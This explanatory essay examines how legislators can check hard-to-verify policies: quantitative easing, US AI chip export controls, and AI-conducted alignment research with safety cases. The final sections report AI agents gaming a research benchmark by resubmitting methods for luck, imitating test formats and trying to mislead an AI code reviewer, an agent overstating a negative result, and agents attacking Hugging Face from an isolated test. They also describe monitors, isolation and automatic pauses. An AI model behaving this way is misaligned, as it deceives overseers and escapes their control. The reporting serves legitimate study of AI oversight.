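Hiring independent researchers would remove the worry about careers at the central bank, but it might not produce one answer. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams of social scientists the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The data covered 31 countries and up to five survey years between 1985 and 2016, and included six questions about the government's role in areas such as pensions and health care. The teams had to submit their plans before running their analyses. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so the teams did not need a striking result to get credit.

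The teams produced 1,253 estimates. With each team weighted equally, about a quarter were significantly negative, 16.9% were significantly positive, and a little more than half were not significantly different from zero. Some teams reached separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, for 89 in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said the data couldn't test it in 12.

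Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread. They recorded 107 choices that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include and which statistical method to use, and they had surveyed the researchers about their expertise and beliefs. Together, these choices and survey answers left unexplained 95.2% of the variation in individual estimates and 82.4% of the variation between teams. Teams with more expertise did not agree with each other more closely.

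The spread looks less alarming on closer inspection. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because immigration might affect support for pensions and for housing differently. Most estimates fell in a narrow range around zero, which agrees with the published study that the teams had first reproduced. He also argues that survey data of this kind are poorly suited to showing cause and effect, and that better data might have brought the teams' results closer together. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agreed that clear hypotheses and careful measurement are important, but said they had deliberately recreated a common situation, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

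Whether the researchers' politics affected their results is still in dispute. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same 1,253 estimates. Teams that favoured more immigration tended to find that it raised support for social programmes, while teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. Combinations of five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. They argue that the 2022 analysis missed this because it held constant the design choices through which a team's politics affect its results. However, the raw gap between the two kinds of team was small and became large only after they adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines.

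Auspurg and Brüderl reported in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026) that a coding error had in effect dropped 80 estimates, from four teams, that contradicted the pattern. With those estimates restored, the effect was no longer significant. Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that there was no coding error and nothing to correct. A finding that depends on how researchers treat four of 71 teams is weak evidence of political bias. But the dispute illustrates the earlier result, since two pairs of experienced researchers analysed the same numbers and disagree about what they show.

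There is less evidence on QE than these teams had. The United States ran three main programmes after 2008, and Fabo and colleagues found 12 studies of the first programme's effect on output, 12 of the second's and four of the third's. If a legislator commissions another study of the next programme, its result will depend partly on researchers' choices that the legislator never sees.

### Losses and other costs

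The 54 studies measured what QE was supposed to achieve. QE also has costs, the most visible of which is a loss on the central bank's own accounts. A central bank pays for bonds by creating reserves, which are deposits that commercial banks hold with it, and it pays interest on them. If it buys $100 billion of bonds that yield 2% while the interest rate on reserves is 0.25%, it earns $1.75 billion a year. If it later has to raise that rate to 5% to fight inflation, it loses $3 billion a year for as long as it holds the bonds. It can sell the bonds instead, but their price will have fallen.

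This happened after 2022. The Fed reported losses of $114.3 billion for 2023 and $77.6 billion for 2024. It doesn't need a rescue, because it can suspend its usual payments to the US Treasury until it has earned the money back, but the government goes without that income. In Britain, the Treasury agreed at the outset to take the profits on the Bank of England's purchases and cover any losses. It collected about £124 billion before the payments reversed in 2022, and it has been paying the Bank since.

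These figures are reliable, but they don't give the net cost to taxpayers. If QE lowered yields, the government also borrowed more cheaply, and if QE raised output, the government collected more tax. Estimating either amount requires estimating what would have happened without QE, so the net cost also depends on the models.

Other harms are harder to trace. Lower yields tend to raise the prices of shares and houses, which helps people who own them and hurts people saving to buy. Purchases may also have contributed to the inflation that followed the pandemic. US consumer prices rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022, the fastest rate in about four decades. But governments had also spent heavily, factories and ports had struggled to meet demand, and energy prices had jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine. Because all of this overlapped, a critic who blames QE for the inflation has the same difficulty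 isolating its effect as a central banker who credits it with the recovery. The 54 studies all came out before the pandemic, so they can't settle the question.

### Rittel and Webber's "wicked" problems

Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, thought this difficulty was common to nearly all public policy. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), they called such problems "wicked", in contrast to "tame" ones such as solving an equation, where everyone can tell when the work is done. One of their reasons was that a solution to a wicked problem has no immediate and no ultimate test. Its consequences keep spreading, and later ones may outweigh the benefits that people saw first. Every attempt also changes the situation, so planners can't try something else from the same starting point. And people disagree about what counts as success.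 Rittel and Webber concluded that policies for social problems can't be meaningfully correct or false.

Quantitative easing fits much of this description. Some of the 30-year bonds the Fed bought in 2020 won't mature until 2050. Savers and borrowers can reasonably disagree about whether lower interest rates are good, even if they agree on exactly what the effects are.

But the claim is too strong if it means that evidence can't count against a policy. The Tennessee lottery did not settle whether the state should have a preschool programme, which also depends on how much people value parents being able to work. Legislators who had expected higher sixth-grade scores could still learn from it that they were wrong.

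Better methods can also narrow the disagreement. Economists look for natural experiments, in which a rule or an accident exposes one group to a policy but not a similar group. In its first programme, the Fed bought bonds backed by mortgages guaranteed by government-sponsored companies, which could not guarantee loans above a certain size. Researchers can therefore compare mortgages just below the limit with those just above it.

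Suppose interest rates fall by 0.8 points on the smaller loans and by 0.3 points on the larger ones. The 0.5-point difference is good evidence that the purchases directly affected the mortgages the Fed was buying. It doesn't show whether the other 0.3 points came from QE, which may have lowered all mortgage rates, or from the recession. A natural experiment like this can provide strong evidence for one step in the causal chain but little about the effect on the whole economy, because the comparison group is part of the same economy.

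*The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, a later paper on public administration, argues that better methods can't resolve wicked problems because the dilemmas come from the way institutions work. It recommends bringing society into the decision and treating opposition as a chance to learn. That makes sense for the conflict between savers and borrowers, but it helps less with the size of the effect on output, since consulting more people won't reveal the value of Ŷ.

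### What a legislator could check

Legislatures don't normally vote on bond purchases. The Fed decides on its own, while the Bank of England needs the Treasury to agree to the maximum amount because the Treasury bears the losses. But suppose a legislator had to approve the next programme.

The purpose matters most, because some purposes are much easier to check than others. In late September 2022, British government bond prices fell so fast that many pension funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. To stop this, the Bank of England offered to buy long-term bonds for 13 working days. It bought £19.3 billion worth, the forced selling eased, and by mid-January it had sold them all. A legislator could have followed most of this from published prices. The panic might have ended without the purchases, but their purpose was narrow, the result was visible within weeks,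 and the central bank could reverse them. A programme meant to raise output by 1.5% over three years has none of these advantages.

For a larger programme, a legislator could still check the exposure to losses before voting, using only arithmetic, once the central bank has published how much it will buy, at roughly what yields, and what it will do with the bonds if interest rates rise. For the $100 billion of bonds yielding 2%, every extra percentage point of interest on reserves costs another $1 billion a year. The legislator can ask what happens if interest rates reach 5%, without having to predict them, and refuse a proposal that doesn't include the answer.

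Approving the purchases in stages would let the legislator check the first stage before deciding on the second. If yields hardly move after the first announcement, and traders hadn't expected it, the legislator has a good reason to question the second stage. A clear fall in yields would be a reason to continue, but yields are only a proxy for output, as tumour size is for survival.

The legislator could not verify the promised effect on output and inflation, before or after the vote. Forecasts with and without the programme wouldn't solve this, because only one of them could be compared with what happened. The legislator would do better to copy the design that Breznau and colleagues used, and pay a dozen teams from outside the central bank the same fee whatever they find. The teams would file their methods in advance and work from the same data. If eleven of them estimated a rise in output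 between 1% and 2%, the legislator would know that the central bank's figure doesn't depend on one group's choices, though all the teams could still share a mistaken assumption. If their estimates ran from −1% to 4%, a central bank that promised 1.5% would be overstating what is known.

Such a review would take months, but in March 2020 central banks announced purchases within days of markets seizing up. A legislator who demanded the review then would in effect be refusing the programme, perhaps during a crash it could have prevented. The teams would have to study past programmes between crises, so that the range of estimates is ready when the next request arrives.

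## Export controls on AI chips

When the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, the Chinese government and some of the companies that buy and sell the chips try to defeat the controls, whereas households that get a cheaper mortgage don't try to defeat the central bank's policy. The result depends on how well attempts to defeat the controls succeed, which nobody knows when the policy starts.

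The controls cover the chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, began to require licences for selling the most powerful chips to anyone in China. It also restricted chipmaking equipment. BIS could make these rules without a vote in Congress because a 2018 law had already given it the power.

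### What officials and analysts claimed in 2022

In its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the controls aim to restrict China's ability to buy and make high-end chips with military uses, such as developing weapons and speeding up commanders' decisions. It is easy to define a test for the restriction on buying. If the controls work, few chips above the limit will reach China, and someone can try to count those that do.

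*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes four chokeholds: on AI chips, on the software for designing them, on the equipment for making them, and on the components of that equipment. With the controls on chipmaking, he wrote, the US government was trying to put one production line out of business. The line belonged to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which had just begun mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, eight years after Intel. (A smaller number means a more advanced chip.) A legislator could check whether these controls worked by waiting to see whether SMIC stopped making advanced chips.

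The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies. Three weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that for advanced chips it must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Anyone could check the old goal by counting generations, but no result could contradict the new one, because any lead might be the largest possible. A legislator who wanted something to check would have had to ask for a number, such as how many months the best Chinese AI models would trail the best American ones by 2026.

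The reason for all of this was to make the United States safer, and the announcement offered no measure of that.

### Rules and workarounds

The 2022 limit applied to chips that could both perform 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia made versions for China, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data at only 400 and so were legal to sell. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its AI model. These chips met the rule but defeated much of its purpose, just as a program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted.

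BIS closed this gap a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip. The table lists the main steps, with those up to 2025 taken from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

| Date | Change in the rules | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest chips and the equipment to make them | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | New measures of performance, which covered the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the H20 |
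| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world | The Trump administration dropped it in May |
| Spring 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Nvidia worked on further chips for China |
| July–August 2025 | BIS allowed H20 sales, with 15% of the proceeds going to the government | Chinese officials urged firms to avoid the H20 |
| January 2026 | BIS would consider sales of the much stronger H200 case by case | Few deliveries until the summer |
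| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms | Too early to tell |

Chinese firms that can't import chips can rent time on chips in Malaysia or Singapore instead. The latest rule requires a licence if a data centre, or a group of linked ones, will give such firms more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H200s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A firm might avoid this requirement by renting 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected data centres. BIS can still require a licence in cases it considers too risky, but only if it finds them.

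In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university. Allen writes that the university bought them through shell companies and kept building leading supercomputers with them. Before the 2022 rules, Chinese firms bought far more chipmaking equipment than they needed because they expected new controls. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers rely on. After China agreed to license them again, BIS withdrew a new licence requirement for chip-design software, one of Allen's four chokeholds.

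Stockpiling also makes it harder to check a proposal before it takes effect. Public review of an export control takes time, as it does for a preschool programme, but it also lets the rival learn what to buy and how long it has to buy it. BIS put the equipment rules into force on the day it announced them and invited comments afterwards.

### Chips sold, smuggled and made in China

In November 2026 a House committee released figures on licences for Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip. By 11 May, BIS had approved sales of 879,868 of these chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that the sellers had applied for, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). In July, however, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according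 to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. If each chip cost about $30,000, that would be 80,000 chips. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, including those BIS had approved.

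Estimates of smuggling are much rougher. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. With a range this wide, a legislator can't tell whether smuggling is a minor or a main source of China's AI chips. One suspected route is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 and had not finished by late 2026.

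China's own production has grown. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). These figures count chips of any quality, so they don't show how much computing power Huawei added. Huawei's sales also don't show how much Chinese factories could make, at least in earlier years, because Huawei used other firms as fronts to get its AI chips made in Taiwan. But the attempt to stop SMIC from making advanced chips failed, as Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in August 2023.

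The equipment controls had some effect. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, though these figures exclude sales through other countries. China could still buy from US allies. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, told investors to expect about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

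The United States still leads China by a wide margin on measures of total computing power. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in their dataset, while China had about 15%. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's machines, and Chinese operators have good reasons not to publicise theirs.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

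The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model ability. An American model has led this index at every point since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Stanford HAI concluded in its annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), the best American model led the best Chinese model by 2.7% in March 2026, and the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but the units differ, so the gap may have narrowed less than the comparison suggests.

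The two sources disagree about whether a Chinese model has ever led, because they measure ability differently. A difference of a few percent on a test can correspond to many months of progress or to almost none. If a legislator had asked in 2022 for a forecast of "the gap" without saying how to measure it, both sides could now claim to have been right.

The gap is also an imperfect measure of what the controls restrict. Chinese developers can read American research and train models on American models' answers without importing a chip. A country could also have an excellent model but too few chips to run it for millions of users or thousands of drones.

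### How supporters and critics read the figures

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, criticizes the chip controls in Townhall. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of US restrictions. He thinks the chip controls are having the same effect. Chinese companies that would have bought from Nvidia now buy from Huawei, giving Huawei money to improve its chips, and customers who switch are hard to win back. American firms lose money they would have spent on research.

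In 2022, Allen considered the argument that blocking Nvidia's sales to China would help Chinese chip designers by giving them customers. The designers had struggled because nearly all their potential customers preferred Nvidia, which had about 95% of China's AI chip market. Allen called the reasoning sound if blocking chip sales were the whole policy, but argued that the equipment controls would stop the designers from making enough chips to benefit.

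Huawei's growth complicates that answer, but supporters of the controls can reply that Huawei would have grown anyway, perhaps faster. China set out in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030, and Huawei had announced plans for a largely Chinese supply chain before the October 2022 rules. (Huawei was reacting to earlier US restrictions, so its plans don't show what China would have done without any.) CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* claims that the best Chinese designers were perhaps only a year behind Nvidia before the controls. If so, the small gap in models might have disappeared without them.

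An invented example shows how much depends on what would have happened without the controls. Suppose China would import 1,000 units of computing power a year without controls, and controls cut this to 200. Chinese factories make 200 units in the first year, and under the controls their output doubles every year. The table gives China's total supply each year. Its last two columns assume different growth rates for Chinese output without the controls.

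| Year | With controls | No controls, output grows 25% a year | No controls, output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 600 | 1,250 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,313 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 1,391 | 2,600 |

If output would have grown by only 25% a year without the controls, they leave China with less computing power for three years and more after that. If output would have doubled every year anyway, the controls leave China with 800 fewer units every year. Only the "with controls" column can be observed, so supporters and critics can agree on every figure in it and still disagree about whether the policy worked.

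A legislator who expects AI to decide the balance of power within three years should favor the controls under either assumption, but one who expects a contest lasting decades has much more reason to worry about the fourth year.

Chinese demand for the H200 is some evidence that the controls still limit what Chinese companies can get. Alibaba alone sought about 950,000 of these chips, more than Huawei shipped to all its customers in half a year, even though the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest design. Buyers who expect to get only part of an order may ask for more than they need, but Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they requested. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, also said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Critics can accept all this and still object that every refused order is a sale for Huawei. The controls have probably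 reduced China's supply of good AI chips so far, but these figures don't show whether that will still be true in ten years.

### A decision that can't be repeated or undone

Policies like preschool can vary from place to place, so researchers can compare them. They can't do this for the October 2022 chip controls, because the United States has one main rival in AI and introduced the controls once. The closest thing to an earlier trial is the satellite rules of 1998. But the satellite makers that took business from American firms already had most of the skills they needed, whereas making the most advanced chips depends on machines that only a few companies in the world can build.

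Once the government imposed the controls, it could also no longer use the threat of them as leverage. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) asked two months afterwards whether the government had squandered future leverage over China, and whether it should have spent longer persuading allies to join. Waiting would have brought in more allies but given Chinese firms more time to stockpile, and there is no way to test now whether that would have worked better.

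Rittel and Webber wrote that every attempt to solve a planning problem changes the situation, and this happened when the US tried to loosen its chip controls. When BIS allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged firms from buying the chip. President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, but China did not allow purchases until the following summer. By then Chinese companies had adapted some of their software to Huawei's chips and the Chinese government had a stronger domestic industry to protect, so lifting all the controls now would not restore Nvidia's former 95% share.

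A legislator can't treat approval as a trial period. If the critics are right, a Chinese competitor will already be rising by the time the evidence is clear. If the supporters are right, lifting the controls as a test would give China chips that BIS can't recall.

### What Congress can check

Congress may soon have a veto over individual sales. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would give it 30 days to block a licence by joint resolution, according to Forkast. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with one bill against chip smuggling and another to press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. None of the three had yet become law. The veto would be weak because a president can refuse to sign a joint resolution, and overriding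 that takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress has similar powers over arms sales but has never blocked one this way.

Lawyers can check parts of each proposal, such as whether BIS has the authority to act and whether the government can legally take a share of the proceeds, now 25% for the H200. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a statute forbids BIS from charging fees for licences. A court can rule on the legality of the government's share without anyone estimating the proposal's effect on China.

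Licence numbers are also checkable if somebody releases them. BIS gave Congress a confidential list of H200 applications by July 2026, and the public saw the figures in November. They allow precise answers to some questions, such as whether BIS approved sales to companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. BIS did so for Tencent, approving 150,000 chips. The Pentagon briefly listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February, but it withdrew the listing and restored it only in June, after BIS had approved their licences.

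Some licence conditions are easier to check than others. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that sellers must have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States, which is easy to confirm. Sellers must also show that the sale won't reduce the production capacity available to American customers. To check that, a legislator would need Nvidia's production plans and an estimate of what it would have made and sold without the sale.

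Enforcement is harder to judge. Congress can count inspections, prosecutions and newly blacklisted firms. In July 2026 a senior Democrat complained that BIS had not blacklisted a Chinese company since the previous October, the longest such gap in more than a decade, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. But a rise in prosecutions could reflect either better policing or more smuggling. Congress can also question officials about how they make decisions. Three unnamed people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, and a committee could check their account against emails and sworn testimony.

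Secrecy makes it harder to judge whether export controls work. BIS has had trouble inspecting buyers in China, and the Chinese military doesn't reveal which chips it uses. American intelligence agencies may know more, but publishing the evidence could expose how they got it. Members of Congress with access to secret briefings can examine some of it, but everyone else has to rely on the word of the officials whose policy they are judging.

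No committee can check whether the controls have made the United States safer. If China has not attacked Taiwan by 2035, the controls may have slowed its weapons programmes, or it may never have planned an attack, and one peaceful decade is little evidence of how high the risk of war was. If China has attacked, critics could argue that the controls gave it less to lose from a war by cutting it off from chips made in Taiwan, and supporters could answer that without the controls it would have fought with better weapons.

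## Research proposals and safety cases for AI systems

The officials who propose a chip licence and the members of Congress who judge it are roughly equal in ability, but several AI safety researchers expect that they will soon have to judge research by AI systems that work much faster than they do and may understand the subject better. The research would be about alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, and its results would help people decide whether the next, more capable system is safe to build.

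Jan Leike set out a plan of this kind in 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. He called its goal a minimum viable product for alignment, borrowing the software industry's term for the simplest usable version of a product. People would only have to build an AI system that does alignment research about as well as the best human experts and is safe enough to use for that work. Copies of it would then work on the harder problem of making superhuman AI systems safe, and people would judge the results.

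The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in a 2025 essay that building a safe human-level AI system first, and using its help to build a safe superhuman one, is no harder than building the superhuman one directly. Anyone who could do the latter could also build a safe system at human level. He also worries that if AI systems take over the work of making AI more capable while safety research still depends on "slow, scarce humans", the humans will probably run out of time.

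### Proposals that only look right

Leike's plan fails if people approve bad research, and critics think they would, because people are easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. One critic's example was AES, a widely used cipher. Designing it may have taken only about a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, mostly by discovering the attacks it would have to withstand, and nobody has yet proved it secure. A supporter of the plan replied that recognising a good cipher, or a successful attack on one, is still easier than inventing it. Both can be right, but people first have to learn how to judge the work, and alignment is a much younger field than cryptography.

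Another critic illustrated the worry with hypothetical numbers. If 2^200 possible proposals would look promising to a human reviewer and only 2^100 of them would work, a system that picked a promising proposal at random would pick a working one about once in 10^30 attempts. If five years of expert study reduced the number of promising proposals to 2^150, the chance would still be about one in 10^15.

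The supporter objected that this calculation applies just as well to proposals by people, and that it would count against any judge who wasn't almost perfect. That is a good objection to the numbers, since neither people nor AI systems pick proposals at random, but the proposer's aim also matters. Human researchers make honest mistakes, and their colleagues usually have good reason to think they want to be right. An AI system trained to win approval may instead find proposals that fool the reviewer, as Wentworth warned. The supporter conceded that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but thought that good work soon becomes easier when well-informed critics have plenty of time.

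Leike doubted that people without help would reject every bad proposal. Like Christiano, he worried less about people rejecting good proposals, because an AI system can always produce more. He relied on the weaker claim that people with AI assistants are better at judging alignment proposals than at producing them.

### Research that can be tested and research that can't

Carlsmith thinks that how well people can judge AI systems' research depends on the kind of research. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters its user, and anyone can see whether the number improved. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where it is less clear whether an experiment was well designed or what its result means, but researchers can test a doubtful interpretation with another experiment. Formal methods, such as mathematical proof, also allow reliable checking, though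 Carlsmith considers them less central to alignment. People have a good record of judging work they can check in these ways, so he is fairly optimistic about handing it to AI systems.

Carlsmith calls the remainder conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing about it. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism. In alignment, it includes describing how AI might become dangerous and planning for systems that nobody has built. People have a much weaker record with such research, and disagreements can last indefinitely. Alignment researchers even disagree about which existing work in their field is good, so an AI system "as good as the top experts" might be good only according to some of them. Research can stop being conceptual when a test becomes possible. For example, the 2018 proposal for AI debate was largely conceptual until models became good enough to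 try it.

Carlsmith would therefore hand the testable research to AI systems first and use it to get better at judging the rest. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of helping people evaluate difficult work. They could also study the insides of AI models for signs of whether a model is trying to do the task well, which would matter most where people can't judge the work itself. A reviewer of a human colleague's paper can draw on both the paper and some knowledge of how the colleague works, and Carlsmith wants something similar for AI.

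He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI researcher as good as top experts won't require major ideas that nobody can test. But he accepts that deciding whether such a system is safe is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine very different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

### Ten faults with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents as researchers on problems where results can be scored. Chen was a fellow at Anthropic and Kirchner works there. They chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, making claims that a source doesn't support, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed ways to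 retrain a small open model, tried them and shared the results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

The researchers measured success on each fault with three to five tests. The score on each test was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that training closed, so a model that went from 40% to 70% scored 0.5. The researchers combined these fractions using a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't do well by improving the model on most tests and ignoring the rest. For example, fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean (the cube root of their product) of 0.4. If training fails to improve the model on one of the tests, the overall score is zero.

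The researchers also tried to stop the agents from passing without fixing the fault. The agents never saw the test questions. A separate program scored each retrained model and disqualified any that had become clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Each fault also had another test that the agents didn't know existed. An AI auditor talked with the model to try to provoke the fault, and the researchers repeated the training on models up to 4.7 times as large.

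For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods the researchers selected also beat the untrained models in almost all the audits, and the gains carried over to the larger models. But when agents optimized a single test, the improvement did not generalize. The hidden tests and audits also mattered because the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault, and the best of 150 noisy scores will be partly luck.

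Some agents tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed them. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it wrote training data that imitated a test's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its code. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported, but nobody knows how much cheating the monitor missed.

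For seven of the faults, 28 people with experience in AI safety research also proposed methods, with up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the people couldn't run experiments and revise their ideas. But it shows why the scores are useful to a veto holder, who could see that a method won even if they couldn't have thought of it, provided the tests were good.

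People had to choose and validate the tests, and the agents could work only on faults that someone had already learned to measure. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive later training on other tasks. In an early trial on a larger system, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% in the audits, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This trial is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the agent was optimizing the audit score itself.

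### Two research questions without a score

Most research questions don't come with a set of tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took one question from each of two unpublished papers, so the answers couldn't be looked up, and gave each question to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own use of the model, and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

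One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the only human help was fixing a bug in the software that ran them. But the authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1, both clear rejections.

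David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the persona paper, noted that the agent appeared to have hand-picked the five main personality traits it studied and had used a measure that might be circular. In the other experiment, the agent tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside the model could do the job. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this conclusion "a huge leap". He also recognised that the paper added little to published work.

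Anyone can understand that six failures don't prove a seventh approach would fail. It takes a specialist to know what earlier researchers had done or which traits would have made a fair test, and these two reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary reviewers are much less reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again.

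AI reviewers found many of the flaws that Africa and Nguyen found, including the unsupported generalization from six approaches to all approaches. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But the AI reviews listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they needed to run better experiments. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

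Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at doing it, which Leike's plan requires. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised bad papers or would have rejected any paper, since neither paper deserved to pass.

Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the researchers publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but developers have since released stronger models. The study found that the right experts can confidently reject visibly poor research, but it didn't test whether they would notice one serious flaw in a polished paper.

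### A safety case for a training run

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI systems should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (including training) and to release.

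Training became a more urgent concern in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from inside a test that was supposed to be isolated. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. Such a run strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, so a model may learn to cheat if cheating is rewarded. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

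The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the safeguards, including reviewing the training data, keeping unalterable records of what agents do, and limiting how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. The table shows what an outside body could check if OpenAI gave it full access to a training run, and what would remain uncertain.

| Part of the safety case | What an outside body could check | What it couldn't establish |
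|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Inspect the network and try to break out | Whether the model will find another way out as it becomes more capable |
| Monitoring of agents | Plant examples of misbehaviour and count how many the monitor catches | Whether it would catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody planted |
| Automatic pause | Leave an urgent alert unanswered and see whether training stops | Whether every serious problem would cause an alert |
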